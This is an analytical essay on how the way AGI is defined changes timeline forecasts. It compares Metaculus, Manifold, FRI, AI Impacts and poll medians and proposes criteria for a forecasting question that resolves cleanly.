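Changing the threshold alone can move a forecast by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years (by 2043), and 99% of them within 50 years (by 2068).

Here the same people answered both questions about the same kind of task. They expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Changing "most" tasks to "virtually all" in a definition of AGI would therefore push these respondents' forecasts back by decades.

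Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both AGI and superintelligence in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for, and superintelligence as a system considerably beyond the best experts. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed. The poll is too small for precise estimates, but many of the people who thought AGI existed clearly didn't mean superintelligence.

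### Two questions on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can assign probabilities to the possible dates of an event, and the site combines these into a community forecast. Of its two popular questions about AGI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a lower bar than the one about the "first general AI system". The criteria for the latter also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

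| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reference human | A typical college-educated person, who could do it all easily | At least some humans |
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, whose judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | At least 75% on every subject of a large multiple-choice test, and 90% on average |
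| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car with a robot; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the system has to identify what is too big. Both questions require a single system to do every task and be able to explain its reasoning, so a company can't present a collection of separate programs as one system.

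Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

On July 26, 2026, Metaculus listed median dates of August 23, 2028, for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The weakly general AI date has been moving later for some time. It was once October 18, 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but that day passed without a qualifying system. Metaculus showed October 2027 in February 2025 and April 2027 that August, and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed October 2027 again two months later. Since the summer of 2025, forecasters have thought weakly general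 AI was about two years away.

The median forecast for the general question has barely changed. It was July 2032 in February 2025 and, according to the Longterm Wiki, September 2032 in March 2026. This is rather surprising, given how quickly AI improved on tests such as ARC-AGI-2 in the same period.

The criteria explain some of this. The weak question requires that a system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train language models on huge amounts of web text, where practice exams are common, so the best models may well break this rule, and outsiders usually can't check. The rule made sense as a way to test learning instead of memory, but the SAT is unlikely to be too hard for a system that can solve research-level mathematics problems, so the rule could now disqualify a model that would have passed without seeing those exams.

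The forecast also depends partly on whether anyone will collect the evidence, which has nothing to do with how well AI can reason. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest based on the Turing test, no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise a comparable test. AI companies earn little by proving that their best models can explore *Montezuma's Revenge*.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is the criterion closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence, because the player has to learn the game from limited experience. One person who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 gave the game and the single-system rule as his reasons. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that learning the rules would no longer be difficult, but the Atari game also requires well-timed jumps, which ARC's turn-based games do not.

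Building the model car is probably the main obstacle for the first general AI system. It requires a robot that can handle small parts, and some people with excellent reasoning couldn't do it because their hands are unsteady. This criterion delays the date for an irrelevant reason if we define AGI by cognitive tasks alone, but it is a modest demand if we define AGI as Gubrud did, by whether a machine could run a factory.

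The criteria could be too easy in other ways. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a system could pass without being able to develop new abilities on its own. The market's estimate was 76% that the question is too weak, but only a handful of people had bet. None of the criteria tests whether a system remembers what it learned the previous week.

Forecasts of related events on Metaculus aren't very consistent with each other either. In February 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the interval between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was about 42 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives April 2031, more than a year before the median date for the first *general* AI system. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and different people may have answered each question. Still, a superintelligence should be able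 to arrange the assembly of a model car, as the general AI question requires.

### A demanding definition, and a milestone that isn't AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys the general public and a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports forecasts for a very demanding kind of AGI, a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI also asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the median answer was 80%.

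FRI then reports a median arrival year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so quoting 2050 without that condition makes the expert panel sound more confident than it is. Suppose one expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it came, a 50% chance of its coming by 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It would reach 50% in a later year, when her conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

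The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts something narrower, an "automated coder" that could do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. The group estimates when this will arrive partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which it said in April 2026 were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

The forecast date here also depends on the threshold. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, it takes four doublings to reach about 250 hours and seven to reach about 2,000. At the forecasters' rate, the three extra doublings add 12 to 14 months. But whatever the threshold, an automated coder need not be AGI, because it might be unable to follow a film or manage a shop. A forecast of when one will arrive is useful to someone who worries about AI speeding up AI research, but listing it in a table of AGI forecasts would be misleading.

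### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The forecasts that do belong in such a table cover most of a century.

| Definition | Reference human | Forecast made | Median | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Typical college-educated person | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| AGI (Cybernews poll) | Well-trained person | October 2026 | 3–5 years away | None |
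| First general AI system (Metaculus) | At least some humans | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Human workers | December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AGI (FRI's experts) | 90th-percentile professional | April–May 2026 | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Human workers | December 2024 | 2098 | None |

The medians range from 2028 to 2098, a spread of 70 years. AI Impacts produced a gap of 56 years by changing only the question, so differences between questions may explain most of the spread. However, the forecasts for Metaculus's two questions are only about four years apart, although one of the questions requires a robot.

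We can't tell from the table how much of the 22-year gap between Metaculus and FRI's experts comes from FRI's much higher bar for AGI and how much comes from who answered. Suppose the people on Metaculus would put FRI's demanding AGI at 2036, and FRI's experts would put Metaculus's weak AGI at 2042. Then eight of the 22 years would come from the definitions and 14 from who answered. If each group instead agreed with the other's date when given the other's definition, all 22 years would come from the definitions. The published medians would be the same in both cases.

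There is good evidence that forecasts depend on who makes them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner than people at two general AI conferences, even though the definitions were the same. According to Portfolio, FRI's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still disagree.

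Forecasts also depend on when they are made. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, although the definition stayed the same. Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey answered in December 2024, before the release of almost every model that now leads the benchmarks, so we don't know what they would say today.

These effects can hide the influence of a definition as well as exaggerate it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey whose definition required machines to do "every or almost every task", which is easier than the "every task" of 2016. If nothing else had changed, the forecast should have been earlier. Yet the overall forecast was 2060, practically the same as in 2016, and among people who answered both surveys it moved from 2062 to 2076. That change was not statistically significant and may be noise, but neither comparison shows the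 earlier date that an easier definition should produce.

Forecasts that use the same definition can still differ because websites summarise them differently. Manifold, where people bet play money, copied Metaculus's question about the first general AI system and showed an expected date of 2036, about four years later than Metaculus's median. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median. If there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060, the median date is 2030, but the average is 2042.

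### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

A forecast can only settle an argument if people can later agree on whether it came true. Manifold's question about whether "weak AGI" would be achieved by the end of 2025 left room for dispute. It was to resolve as "yes" if industry experts agreed that this had happened, but its author didn't say which experts, how many had to agree, or what they should look at. One reader refused to bet on those terms because he thought industry experts were biased. Brockman and Huang, who both work in the industry, have since declared that AGI is here.

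The same question could be rewritten as "Before January 1, 2028, will one AI system do as well as an ordinary adult on ten kinds of mental task?", with the details moved into the rules.

| What to specify | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Reference human | Nobody | 200 randomly recruited adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Task list | None | 50 new, private tasks for each of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, including corrections to remember for a week |
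| Success rate | "Achieved" | At or above the adults' median on at least five faculties, and above the bottom 14% on all ten |
| Cost limit | None | Running the AI costs no more than paying the median adult for the same tasks |
| Harness | Any | One harness that every customer can use, without changes between tasks or human help |
| Judge | "Industry experts" | Three named testers with no financial interest in AI, by majority vote |

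The success rate allows for people's weakest abilities, so with the correlations assumed earlier, up to half of all adults could pass.

The other rules can change the answer too. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 would break the cost limit, because it cost far more than the human players did. Astra's score on that test also depends on the harness, so two forecasters who expected very different scores could both claim to be right unless they had agreed on which harness to use.

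It also helps to decide in advance what happens if nobody runs the test. On most forecasting sites, a question resolves as "no" when the deadline passes without a demonstration, whether AI failed the test or nobody ran it. The rewritten question should instead become void if the testers haven't done their work by the deadline. The author would also have to pay for the test. If each task takes ten minutes, the 200 adults would work for about 16,700 hours in total, which at $20 an hour costs roughly $330,000, and that expense is probably one reason people write vague questions.

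Careful wording can cause problems too. The Metaculus question was quite precise, and some of its criteria became a nuisance within a few years because they named a particular exam, game and prize. It is safer to fix the rules for choosing tasks and let the testers write new tasks. Even then, somebody will say that a system which passed isn't really AGI. The question writer can find out how much this disagreement matters to the forecast by copying AI Impacts' design and randomly giving half of the forecasters the rewritten question and the other half a version that replaces the ordinary adults with professionals at the 90th percentile. If the versions are otherwise identical, the difference between the forecast dates shows the effect of changing the reference human.
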